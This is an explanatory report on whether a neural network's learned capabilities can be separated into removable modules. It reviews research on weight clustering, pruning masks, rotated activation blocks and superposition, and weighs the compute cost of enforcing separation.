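# Whether learned capabilities can be separated into modules, and what it costs to enforce the separation

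## What does it mean to separate capabilities, and what can it cost?

Ordinary training tends to spread each of a neural network's abilities over many parameters that other abilities also use, so changing one ability changes the others. This is usually called entanglement. For example, trying to delete what a language model knows about viruses will probably damage its knowledge of general biology too.

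Some researchers want networks that divide more cleanly into parts. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, want a developer to be able to switch off a model's knowledge of virology or cybersecurity for most users and leave it on for the few who need it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, want networks whose inner workings a person can trace by hand. Both aims need parts with separate jobs, which ordinary training seldom produces. Enforcing the separation may reduce performance, and experiments can measure by how much once "part", "job" and "cost" are defined.

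### How a network learns

An artificial neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its elements are units (or neurons), each of which holds one number, its activation. Units sit in layers. To get its activation, a unit multiplies each number arriving from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve that bends or clips it. For a whole layer at once this is

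$$h = \varphi(Wx + b),$$

where $x$ is the list of incoming numbers, $W$ the table of weights, $b$ the biases and $\varphi$ the curve. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Most language models are transformers, which alternate layers of this plain kind (MLP blocks, in the jargon) with attention layers that carry information from one position in a text to another.

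A training program sets the network's weights, starting from random values. At each step, it runs the network on a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word, averaged over the text. The program then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which shows whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. It changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A training run consists of thousands or millions of these steps.

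Training doesn't specify what each weight is for. A batch of virology papers and a batch of recipes both update the same weights, and any arrangement of them that lowers the loss is acceptable. Many arrangements fit the data equally well, and inductive bias is whatever makes training settle on some of them rather than others.

### Capabilities and modules

Roland and colleagues informally define a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. A more formal definition is hard to give because nobody has a complete list of the tasks a language model can do. In practice, a researcher picks a body of data, such as virology papers, and measures the model's loss or accuracy on passages left out of its training data. The boundaries of a capability therefore depend on how the researcher sorts the data, and two capabilities that are sorted separately may still require much of the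 same knowledge.

Here, a module is a part of a network that does one job and that an engineer can remove with little effect on the network's other jobs. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) describes a system more generally as modular if it consists of subsystems whose elements are strongly linked to each other and weakly linked to everything else. It adds that modules typically specialise, exchange information only when they need to, and otherwise work on their own. This description combines a property of wiring with a property of function, and a system can have one without the other.

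Structural modularity means that a network's units are wired in groups, with dense connections within each group and few between them. For example, a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 100 × 100 = 10,000 weights if every input connects to every output. Cutting the connections between the first 50 inputs and the last 50 outputs, and between the last 50 inputs and the first 50 outputs, leaves two separate 50-by-50 blocks with 5,000 weights in total. Each output then receives only half the inputs. If the later layers also keep the two halves separate, an engineer can delete one block without changing what the other computes. A gradient update to one block doesn't change the other's weights.

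But neither half can reuse what the other has learned. Suppose both handle English text and would benefit from a unit that detects plural nouns. In the full layer, one detector can serve all 100 outputs. After the split, each block has to use some of its own units to learn a detector from its own share of the data. Widening the layer restores the number of weights (two blocks of about 71 by 71 again hold some 10,000), but each block still needs its own detector because none of the new weights connect the two blocks.

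Network scientists put a number on this kind of structure with a quantity $Q$: the share of connections that stay inside groups, minus the share that random rewiring would put there. For two equal groups with complete wiring inside, and a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between them, the share inside is $1/(1+p)$ and random rewiring gives one half. So

$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}.$$

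The full layer has $Q = 0$, and the split layer has $Q = 0.5$, the most that two equal groups can reach. Restoring a tenth of the missing connections (500) only lowers $Q$ to 0.41, so the layer still looks very modular.

The other property is functional modularity, which means that different parts do different jobs. Researchers test for it by removing or altering parts to see what fails. Switching a part off, by setting it to zero or to its average value, is called ablation. The strictest standard, double dissociation, comes from neuroscience. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) require it in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*: removing part A must harm task 1 and spare task 2, while removing part B must do the reverse. The first result alone is not enough, because task 2 may be easier and able to survive damage anywhere.

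Two clear clusters in a network's wiring are poor evidence of two separate functions, and experiments on toy networks are enough to show this. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built two sub-networks of 100 units each and showed each one a handwritten digit. The whole network had to report one digit or the other, depending on whether both were odd or both even. The halves need to exchange only one bit, whether a digit is odd or even, so each half could specialise in its own digit. Béna and Goodman varied the number of connections between the halves and measured specialisation in three ways. On two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise only when the modularity $Q$ passed 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the possible cross-connections in place. At $Q = 0.35$, with roughly 18% in place, there was little or none. Their larger follow-up,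 *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), found that specialisation also needed inputs that were themselves separable, and that it appeared most readily when the network was short of units or connections. Both papers acknowledge that their networks are toy models.

Functions can also be separable when no group of units is. Suppose two units store quantities $a$ and $b$ in mixed form, the first holding $a + b$ and the second $a - b$. Switching off either unit spoils both quantities, so testing units one at a time would suggest that $a$ and $b$ cannot be separated. But the sum of the two activations is $2a$ and their difference is $2b$. Removing the sum, which is a direction in activation space that spans both units, deletes $a$ and leaves $b$ untouched. Saha and colleagues use this idea to define modularity at different levels of strictness. The strictest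 level requires distinct computations to occupy distinct units. The next allows a rotation of the axes, as in the example, and the loosest allows any invertible linear map that does not stretch the space too far. A claim that a network is or is not modular means little unless it specifies the level. These definitions also distinguish modularity, which concerns whether one computation survives the loss of another, from superposition, which is the storing of more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

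### Four things called sparsity

Most attempts to separate capabilities rely on sparsity, a word that covers at least four arrangements. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short forum post about Gao and colleagues' approach, distinguishes three of them. The layer with 10,000 weights can illustrate them all.

Weight sparsity means that most weights are exactly zero. In the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. At that rate, the example layer would have ten nonzero weights. The zeros can fall anywhere, so a sparse layer need not have modules. If 5,000 zeros were scattered at random over the example layer, it would have as many zeros as the split layer, but each output would still read about 25 inputs from each half.

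Activation sparsity limits how many units are active at once, and which units are active changes from input to input. If only one unit in four can be active, 25 of the 100 outputs are nonzero for one sentence and a different 25 for the next. All 10,000 weights can still be nonzero, and all of them may matter over a day's use.

A feature is whatever in a network represents one recognisable property of the input, such as "inside a quotation". A network has circuit sparsity when most features have no connection to most other features. A circuit is the set of units and connections that carries out one behaviour, and when circuits are sparse, a person can hope to follow one from start to finish. If we treat each unit as a feature, weight sparsity guarantees circuit sparsity. The post adds that weight sparsity comes at "a terrible cost" in training and is not the only way to achieve circuit sparsity.

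Expert sparsity is found in mixture-of-experts models, a common design for large language models. A layer holds several blocks called experts, and a small learned router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of them. With eight copies of the example layer and one in use per token, the model stores 80,000 weights and uses 10,000 at a time. Gao and colleagues class such models as weight-dense because nearly all their weights are nonzero. Despite the name, an expert need not specialize in a subject such as virology. The router learns whatever division lowers the loss, and nothing in training directs it to keep a subject in one expert. Other designs, such as the one Roland and colleagues propose, use labels on the data to decide which block learns what.

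### Cost to induce and cost to enforce

Modular structure has two costs. The cost to induce is how strong and how specific the training pressure must be before the structure appears. The cost to enforce is the capability the network loses, at equal compute, once the structure is in place, or the extra compute needed to recover that capability. These are working definitions, since the literature has no standard terms for the two, and papers that report one often don't measure the other.

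Separation that is hard to induce need not reduce performance much. In the digit experiment, most measures changed little until about 99% of the cross-connections were cut. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization in recurrent neural networks* describes networks that had to hold two independent items in memory. The task is well suited to a division of labour, but the networks mixed the two items. They divided the work only under an explicit penalty on mutual information, which measures how much the activity of one group of units reveals about the other's. According to the paper, the method keeps task performance high. The tasks were simple and the experimenters had fixed the two groups in advance, so the result does not generalize far, but it is a counterexample to the assumption that whatever training avoids must be bad for the network.

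The cost to enforce has at least four sources, and a single figure for "the cost of modularity" usually lumps several together.

Forbidding connections reduces a network's expressive power, meaning it can compute fewer functions. The split layer, for example, can't compute any function in which a left input affects a right output. This loss matters only if the best solution to the task uses the forbidden connections.

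Enforcing separation can also make optimisation harder. Gradient descent may fail to find a good sparse or modular solution even when one exists. Gao and colleagues report that their procedure leaves many "dead" neurons, which no longer contribute anything, and that training became stable only when they limited the size of the gradient. They also had to start from a dense network and remove weights gradually over the first half of training. Salatiello points out a related problem in modular designs. If a router makes all-or-nothing choices among modules, plain gradient descent cannot train the whole system, because there is no slope to follow between "on" and "off". Soft choices, where every module takes part to some degree, avoid this problem but lose the savings from running only some of the modules.

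Irregular sparsity is also a poor fit for graphics processors, which get their speed from special circuits that multiply large, solid tiles of numbers. Gao and colleagues cite roughly 989 trillion operations a second for these circuits on Nvidia's H100 chip, against about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Zeros in irregular places break up the tiles, so a program must either multiply by all the zeros or use the slower part of the chip. They argue that even purpose-built chips could not close the gap entirely, because wiring that can route any weight anywhere takes up room that arithmetic circuits could use. The two 50 by 50 blocks avoid this problem because they are just two smaller solid tiles, which a processor handles easily.

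The last source is labels and data. To keep virology in its own module, or out of the model altogether, somebody has to label each document as virology or not. Missing a virology document lets the capability leak into the rest of the network, while wrongly labelling other documents as virology takes away text that the model needed for something else. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) gives an idea of the size of the second loss. When a strict filter removed biology and related material from the training data, the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry fell to a level that an unfiltered model would reach with 67% less compute. With a weaker filter, the figure was 7%. Both losses came from filtering the data, not from the network's architecture.

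### Putting a number on it: the compute ratio

Loss is awkward to compare across subjects. It falls quickly at the start of training and ever more slowly later on, so a small gap near the end can stand for a great deal of computing. Roland and colleagues therefore translate loss into compute. They train an unrestricted baseline on all the data, record its loss on each dataset as training goes on, and fit a smooth curve $L_i(s)$ that gives the baseline's loss on dataset $i$ after $s$ steps. Reading the curve backwards, $L_i^{-1}(\ell)$ is the step at which the baseline reached loss $\ell$. The compute ratio of a model $M$ on dataset $D_i$ is

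$$\mathrm{CR}(M, D_i) = \frac{L_i^{-1}\big(\ell(M, D_i)\big)}{L_i^{-1}\big(\ell(M_{\mathrm{BL}}, D_i)\big)},$$

where $\ell(M, D_i)$ is the final loss of the model under test and $\ell(M_{\mathrm{BL}}, D_i)$ that of the baseline. Say the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and a modular model finishes with the loss that the baseline had at step 6,100. Its compute ratio is 0.61. In effect, 39% of the training went to waste on that dataset.

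The fitted curve is a power law, $L_i(s) = A_i(s + s_{0,i})^{-\alpha_i}$. Raw loss is misleading because the same percentage increase can be equivalent to removing different amounts of training, depending on how steeply loss falls on that subject. Suppose a model's final loss is 5% above the baseline's, and the offset $s_{0,i}$ is small enough to ignore. If the exponent $\alpha_i$ is 0.1, the compute ratio is $1.05^{-10}$, or 0.61, which is equivalent to removing about two fifths of the training. If the exponent is 0.2, the ratio is $1.05^{-5}$, or 0.78, which is equivalent to removing about one fifth.

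The ideal score is 1 or more on retain data, where the model should stay good, and 0 on forget data, where it should become poor. Real models do not get close to 0. A model that has never seen a virology paper still knows English and some general biology, so it does much better on virology than an untrained network would. A more realistic target for forget data is the score of a model trained without it.

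Other groups use similar measures under other names. *Beyond Data Filtering* reports a "compute penalty", the percentage of compute that the baseline could have saved, so its 67% corresponds to a ratio of 0.33. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports a "relative compute slowdown", the baseline compute that would match a given loss divided by the compute actually spent. Both papers use baselines trained at several different budgets, while Roland and colleagues use intermediate points from a single baseline run. The figures are roughly comparable, but probably not to the second decimal, because a run that is 61% complete has usually not yet had the final phase of small updates and tends to do worse than a run planned to be that short.

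The compute ratio depends only on the final loss, so a model that takes ten times as long per step on real hardware can still score 1. Time per step has to be measured separately. The ratio alone also doesn't determine how much training the modular model would need to catch up with the baseline. At a ratio of 0.61, it would need about 1.6 times as much if its loss falls along a curve as steep as the baseline's. If the curve is shallower, it would need more, and the multiple grows with the size of the model. If the modular model has lost expressive power, it may never catch up.

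### Necessary work or by-product

Why would separation cost anything? There are two broad hypotheses.

On one view, entanglement is necessary because capabilities overlap and a network can fit them all into its limited number of units only by sharing. If so, separation always reduces capability, because it prevents useful sharing. The plural-noun detector is a small example. Gao and colleagues found that some concepts in their sparse models remained spread over several units despite heavy pressure against it, and they suggest that a little superposition may be fundamentally advantageous. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible by any method, including their own, when an unwanted capability overlaps heavily with a wanted one.

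The other hypothesis is that entanglement is a by-product of how people train networks, and that a well-aimed method can remove it with little sacrifice. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for this. Kumar and colleagues took a small network from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by picking the ones they liked. The network draws a skull by turning each pixel's coordinates into a colour. They then trained a second network by ordinary gradient descent to draw the same skull. Each unit in these networks has a value at every pixel, so it can be displayed as a picture. These pictures are orderly in the Picbreeder network but jumbled in the trained one, although the two networks' outputs are practically the same. Kumar and colleagues compare the jumble to spaghetti code, with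 one concept split over several places and unrelated concepts tied together. The Picbreeder network shows that this entanglement isn't necessary for drawing that skull.

That result shows what is possible for one picture. Kumar and colleagues call the domain a toy one and do not claim that gradient descent must always end this way. The result also leaves open whether anyone can produce the orderly version on purpose, since the Picbreeder visitors were not aiming for a skull when they started. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) try to do so by training a second network to compress the first network's activations, and penalising the first when its activations are hard to compress. On a Picbreeder butterfly, this gave visibly more regular units with nearly the same output. On a small arithmetic task (division modulo 97), a transformer with the penalty reached 99% accuracy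 on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the usual steps, counting only the transformer's own steps. Neither experiment tested whether one could delete a capability and keep the rest, so neither shows that a more regular representation contains removable modules.

The hypotheses predict different things. If entanglement is necessary for performance, the compute ratio on retain data should stay below 1 whatever method imposes the separation, and it should drop furthest for capabilities that have the most in common. If entanglement is a by-product, the ratio should depend mainly on the method, so a blunt constraint could reduce it a lot where a better one would barely change it. Slow hardware isn't evidence for either hypothesis, which is one reason to distinguish the four sources of cost. Different hypotheses could also be true of different capabilities. For example, a network might benefit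 greatly from mixing virology with the rest of biology but not from mixing it with Lisp.

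## Are ordinarily trained networks already modular?

If ordinary training already produced modules that people had overlooked, there would be no need to enforce the separation. Since about 2020, researchers have searched trained networks for such modules, first in the pattern of the weights, then in the particular weights each task needs, and most recently in directions of activity across many units. The answer depends a good deal on the method, because each method counts something different as a module.

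### Clusters in the weights

The simplest method ignores what a network does and looks only at its wiring. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated each unit as a point and joined units in neighbouring layers by lines as thick as the absolute value of the weight between them. A standard algorithm then divided the points into $k = 12$ groups, keeping the thick lines inside groups as far as it could. The score for a division is the normalised cut, which *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) had already used:

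$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

Here $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total weight of the connections leaving group $X_i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of the connection weights of all units in the group. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives roughly the share of a group's connection weight that crosses its border. The n-cut would be zero for two layers that split into halves with no connections between them.

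Any uneven set of weights forms some clusters by chance, so Filan and colleagues compared each network with 50 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. In plain networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, about 83.5% of the weight ran between clusters, against 84.7% in the shuffled copies. Pruning 90% of the weights lowered the share to 74%, against 77% in the shuffled copies. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, widened the gap to 70% against 77%. These differences are statistically solid, since every network had a smaller share of its weight between clusters than all 50 of its shuffled copies, but a network with 70% of its weight between clusters is still far from modular.

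Convolutional networks, the usual design for images, gave mixed results. A mid-sized one trained with both dropout and pruning was clearly more clustered than its shuffles (53% against 66%). Small ones mostly weren't, and after pruning they tended to be less clustered than their shuffles. All six large photograph classifiers were more clustered than their shuffles, but the difference for ResNet-50 was small (34.4% against 34.9%). Nearly all of ResNet-50's clustering came from the layout of its layers and the spread of its weight sizes, rather than from where training had put the large weights.

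If clusters reflect separate tasks, a network that learns two unrelated tasks should be more clustered than one that learns either alone. Filan and colleagues tested this with digit recognition and counting vertical lines, and the network trained on both was more clustered than one of the single-task networks but less clustered than the other. Another experiment gave the idea more support. When a network had to add two digits shown side by side, its clustering differed more from that of its shuffled versions than when both halves showed the same digit, as one would expect if it processed the halves partly in parallel.

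In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) then tested what such clusters do. They switched off each cluster, one layer at a time, and compared the damage with that from 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. Clusters were unusually important to overall accuracy more often than chance would predict. But the damage almost never fell on particular classes of image, and it was often spread more evenly than the damage from a random group, so one couldn't remove a cluster to delete "ship" and keep "truck". The units in a cluster probably do respond to related things, though, because a single artificial image could excite a whole cluster more strongly than it could a random group.

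Changing a network's starting weights can make its wiring more clustered with little loss of accuracy. Filan and colleagues started some fully connected networks with stronger weights inside ten random groups and weaker ones between them, then trained as usual. After pruning, 48% of the weight was on connections between groups, and test accuracy on digits was 98.3%, against 98.4% with ordinary starting weights. The same method had little effect on convolutional networks. Given the lesion results, it isn't safe to assume that the groups did separate jobs.

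### Masks that keep only what one task needs

Two jobs can share a unit and still use different weights, in which case the unit is little more than a wire. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, therefore searched for modules among individual weights. They trained a network normally and froze it. Next they gave each weight a number $l_i$ that set the probability of keeping it, starting at 0.9, and adjusted only these numbers to minimise

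$$\text{loss on one task} + \alpha \sum_i l_i .$$

The second term pushes every weight towards removal, so the mask keeps only weights that help with the task. The mask either keeps a weight or removes it, so it cannot change the network's function by rescaling weights. The weights left at the end are the candidate module. Inverting the mask removes exactly those weights and shows whether the network can still do the other tasks.

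In one experiment, networks learned to add and to multiply two-digit numbers (modulo 100), with a switch in the input to select the operation. The masks for the two operations overlapped a lot near the input and output and less in the middle. In a plain feedforward network, the weights kept by the addition mask still added when the switch was set to multiply. In an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input in steps and feeds its activity from each step into the next, the same procedure mostly produced invalid answers, so the two operations were more intertwined.

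In their other arithmetic test, the network had to compute $a + b$ and $c + d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The networks learned addition separately for each sum, although one adder could serve both. In an LSTM, removing the weights for the first sum cut accuracy on that sum to 2% and left accuracy on the second at 100%. Removing the weights for the second sum had the reverse effect. In the feedforward network, accuracy fell to about 20% on the sum whose weights were removed and stayed at 92% or higher on the other.

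This is a textbook double dissociation, but the two parts do the same job and differ in where numbers enter and leave. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because numbers from different places must reach the shared adder in the same format, and in an ordinary network the weights that carry data also transform it. A double dissociation therefore shows that two parts are independent, but it doesn't show that they divide the work sensibly, and this kind of separation may even be wasteful.

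The same lack of reuse showed up in SCAN, a task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to translate the full range of commands, then learned a mask on a subset that contained every necessary rule but used "jump" only by itself. The masked network failed on "jump" in combination with other words, and the mask had removed almost half of the LSTM's output weights for the jump move. Apparently the network relied on weights for particular combinations and had no general routine for "twice".

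Csordás and colleagues also used masks to find weights in image classifiers that mattered to only one class. When they removed those specific to airplanes, accuracy on airplanes fell sharply, while accuracy on other classes barely fell. The network labelled airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues had found almost no class-specific damage. The two results are compatible because Csordás and colleagues targeted a class and could select individual weights, while Hod and colleagues removed whole units in clusters chosen without regard to class.

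In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used pruning to study a range of vision and language models. They found that networks often handle a task's subroutines in separate subnetworks, and that removing one subnetwork can leave the others working. A network can separate its subroutines without reusing them, so this finding doesn't contradict the failure of reuse in the double-addition task.

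The weakness of all mask studies is that choosing which of many thousands of weights to delete is itself a kind of training, and it could assemble a working adder from weights that did something else in the full network. The same doubt applies to pruned circuits in language models. The inverted mask is better evidence because it shows what the rest of the network can do without the supposed module.

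### Modules in rotated directions

Saha and colleagues looked for modules in combinations of units. Their method takes the activations $h$ of $D$ units and multiplies them by an invertible $D \times D$ matrix $Q$, whose output it divides into three blocks:

$$z = Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{res}}\,].$$

The first block is meant to hold what function A needs, the second what function B needs, and the residual everything else. The network stays frozen, and the three levels of modularity differ in what $Q$ may do. It may only reorder units, only rotate the space, or be any invertible linear map with a bounded condition number (the ratio of its greatest to its least stretching).

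The most direct tests used recurrent networks of 256 units. Saha and colleagues fitted $Q$ together with two linear readouts, one of which had to solve task A from $z_A$ alone and the other task B from $z_B$ alone. Then they ran the network on new trials. At every time step they set one block to zero, converted the result back with $Q^{-1}$, and let the network carry on. They scored the damage with a double dissociation index:

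$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\big(\min(\Delta_A^{\text{sel}}, \Delta_B^{\text{sel}}) - \max(\Delta_A^{\text{col}}, \Delta_B^{\text{col}}),\; 0\big),$$

where the $\Delta^{\text{sel}}$ terms are the accuracy lost on the targeted tasks and the $\Delta^{\text{col}}$ terms the collateral losses on the other task. One weak effect or one bad spillover is enough to ruin the score.

In one experiment, ten networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour at once, plus a signal for which of the two to report. The intact networks scored 87% on both. Zeroing the motion block cut motion accuracy to 51% and colour only to 84%. Zeroing the colour block cut colour to 56% and motion to 85%. The smaller targeted loss is 31 points and the larger collateral loss about 4, which gives an index of about 0.28. Because guessing scores 50%, erasing the information completely would give an index of at most about 0.37,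 so these networks reached about three quarters of the maximum. Neither reordering nor rotation produced a dissociation in these networks.

A second set of networks learned 11 tasks each. Saha and colleagues compared two of the tasks that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. They trained one version of the networks with softplus, a curve that smoothly flattens negative values towards zero, and another with tanh, which squeezes values between −1 and 1. Both versions exceeded 95% accuracy on all 11 tasks.

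| Network | Pair of tasks | Single units | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | Opposite direction / stronger stimulus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | Opposite direction / stronger stimulus | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh | Motion / colour | near 0 | near 0 | 0.28 |

For tasks that share computation, the method found almost no modular structure. One pair was the stronger-stimulus task with and without a delay between the stimuli. Another pair added a second, irrelevant source of stimuli. Even with the most favourable settings, the linear map scored at most 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. The separable tasks did not divide up the whole network either, since zeroing the residual block in the motion and colour networks reduced performance on both tasks to 72%.

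Saha and colleagues also tried to separate content from style in pretrained vision models, and grammar from meaning in pretrained language models. They fitted $Q$ by contrasting examples that matched in one property and differed in the other. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, an image's nearest neighbours in the style block shared its style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content block did. Neighbours in the content block shared its content 5 times as often as those in the style block. Reordering units gave ratios close to 1, where 1 means no separation. Results were similar for GPT-2 XL and two smaller language models. In the ResNet family of image classifiers, even the linear map barely separated style from content.

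### Could the map create the modules it reports?

With 256 units, $Q$ has 65,536 adjustable entries, so the worry is serious. Saha and colleagues tested it on the motion and colour networks, where the fitted maps had an average index of 0.261. Maps refitted to shuffled target answers, five per network, averaged 0.010. Random maps with the same amounts of stretching but in random orientations, 100 per network, averaged 0.0009. No control map scored as high as the fitted map for its network. In Swin-Base, shuffling the content and style labels also removed the separation.

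These controls rule out a map that can split anything, but a map could still separate two answers that the network computed together. Suppose the answer to task A can be read from the activations $h$ as $u \cdot h$ and the answer to task B as $v \cdot h$. As long as $u$ and $v$ aren't parallel, some invertible matrix $Q$ has them as its first two rows. Zeroing the first coordinate of $Qh$ then erases A's answer and leaves B's unchanged, however the network computed them. If $u$ and $v$ are nearly parallel, the split still works, but the map has a higher condition number. For two directions in a plane at angle $\theta$, the condition number is $\cot(\theta/2)$, which is 1 at a right angle and about 11 at ten degrees. Some of the maps for Swin-Base had condition numbers of about 10,000, although most were far lower.

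Shuffled labels can't settle this, because no readout could predict them on new data, so the map would fail however the network was organised. Another control tried to separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit's category. It was also bound to fail, and did, because the exact content determines the category. The vision and language results therefore mostly show that linear readouts can recover both properties fairly independently. Although the paper's abstract describes these results as dissociations under ablation, the test was nearest-neighbour retrieval. Saha and colleagues list checking the effect on behaviour as a next step.

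The recurrent networks provide much better evidence, because the ablated activity passes back through the network at every step. A split that fit the activity at only one moment would probably be mixed again at later steps. Saha and colleagues also used regression to find the single directions that best predicted motion and colour. Those directions explained about 77% of the variation, yet deleting them changed accuracy by less than half a point. So the network need not rely on a direction that predicts a feature well, and the fitted blocks passed a harder test because ablation measures what the network uses.

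The fitting favours the looser maps in one way. The procedure estimated the dissociation every 100 rounds and kept the best map so far, and the linear search started from the fitted rotation. This makes the gap between 0.37 and 0.47 hard to interpret, but it is unlikely to explain a gap between 0.01 and 0.26.

### What follows about entanglement

If two tasks separate along directions that are rotated relative to the individual units, an engineer who knows the rotation $Q$ can switch one task off and leave the other mostly intact, even if every unit contributes to both.

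However, this report defines entanglement in terms of parameters, and the blocks are made of activity. Even if the recurrent weights were perfectly modular in the new coordinates, forming a matrix $B$ with two separate blocks, the actual weights would be $W = Q^{-1}BQ$. This matrix generally has no zeros, so changing a single weight could disturb both tasks. Zeroing a block of activity also leaves the parameters in place, so anyone with a copy of the network could undo it. Saha and colleagues didn't test whether further training on one task would impair performance on the other. They also separated only two functions at a time, and none of their pairs resembles virology and general biology, let alone a skill that nearly every task uses.

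The softplus and tanh networks were the same size and learned the same tasks to above 95% accuracy, but only the softplus networks used separate units for the two unrelated tasks. Mixing those tasks within units was therefore unnecessary and resulted from the choice of activation function. Avoiding it reduced accuracy little, if at all. The tasks with shared computation stayed entangled with both activation functions, as one would expect if some entanglement reflects real overlap between capabilities.

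## Why does ordinary training produce entangled structure?

Saha and colleagues found in tanh networks that ordinary training sometimes mixes tasks that a network could keep apart. Several mechanisms can cause this, including superposition, which lowers the loss, so undoing it should hurt performance. Other mechanisms don't change the loss, and a developer might be able to reverse their effects without hurting performance.

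### Sharing dimensions to save space

A layer of 100 units has room for only 100 features in directions at right angles to each other. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn to exceed this limit when features are rare. Their networks take a list of feature values $x$, squeeze it into a shorter list $h = Wx$, and reconstruct the original as

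$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. Reading a feature along its own direction also picks up part of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. This effect is called interference.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, give an example with three features in two dimensions that is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the others. The three directions have length 1 and lie at 120 degrees to each other, so the product $w_i \cdot w_j$ of any two is $\cos 120° = -\tfrac12$. With no bias, the reading for feature $i$ is

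$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_i - \tfrac12 x_j - \tfrac12 x_k\big).$$

| Features on | Probability | Readings | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(1-p)^3$ | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| One | $3p(1-p)^2$ | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Two | $3p^2(1-p)$ | ½, ½, 0 | ½ |
| Three | $p^3$ | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

The expected squared error is therefore

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 3p^2(1-p) + 3p^3 = \tfrac32\,p^2(1+p).$$

The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and drop the third. The best constant guess for the dropped feature is its average, $p$, which gives an expected squared error of $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$.

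At $p = 0.01$, sharing gives an error of 1.5 × 0.0001 × 1.01, or about 0.00015, while dropping a feature gives 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099, which is about 65 times as large. At $p = 0.5$, sharing gives 1.5 × 0.25 × 1.5, or about 0.56, and dropping gives 0.25, so separation is better. The two errors are equal at $p = 1/3$.

The ReLU is essential. Without it, one active feature would produce a reading of −½ for each of the other two, and the error at $p = 0.01$ would be about 0.015, which is worse than dropping a feature.

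Sharing dimensions makes it harder to remove one feature without affecting the others. Suppose we delete feature 1 by removing its direction from $h$. When only feature 2 is on, feature 2's reading falls from 1 to ¾, because part of its direction lay along the deleted one. When features 2 and 3 are both on, each reading falls from ½ to 0. If each feature had its own dimension, deleting one would not affect the others.

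Elhage and colleagues trained networks to see how they would arrange five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. A network trained on dense data stored the two most important features in a dimension each and did not store the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. These features take any value from 0 to 1 when present, so the exact thresholds differ from those in the on-off example. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) gives a similar condition for a different toy model, in which features can share dimensions only if their kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, exceeds that of a bell curve. An on-off feature meets that condition if it is on less than about 21% of the time (or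 more than 79%).

The worked example assumes independent features, but two features that never occur together can share a dimension without error by pointing in opposite directions. Under superposition, we should therefore expect unrelated subjects, such as virology and Lisp, to share dimensions, because they seldom appear in the same passage. This differs from two tasks sharing a plural-noun detector that both need. The arrangement of features that often occur together is harder to predict. According to Shi and colleagues, such features may need separate directions, or they may point in similar directions and help to reconstruct each other.

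Layers also compute new features, and here sharing saves units rather than weights. Shi and colleagues review a construction by Adler and Shavit that computes $N$ two-input logical ANDs with on the order of $\sqrt{N}\log N$ units. The obvious design uses one unit per AND, with two incoming weights and a bias, for about $3N$ parameters. The shared design needs on the order of $N \log^2 N$ parameters, so it doesn't save any. Using fewer units is still valuable in a dense layer, because each unit adds a full row of weights. A network whose weights were mostly zero could have more units and might have less need to share them. However, these bounds are for special families of tasks with at most two inputs on at once, and they don't show what trained networks do.

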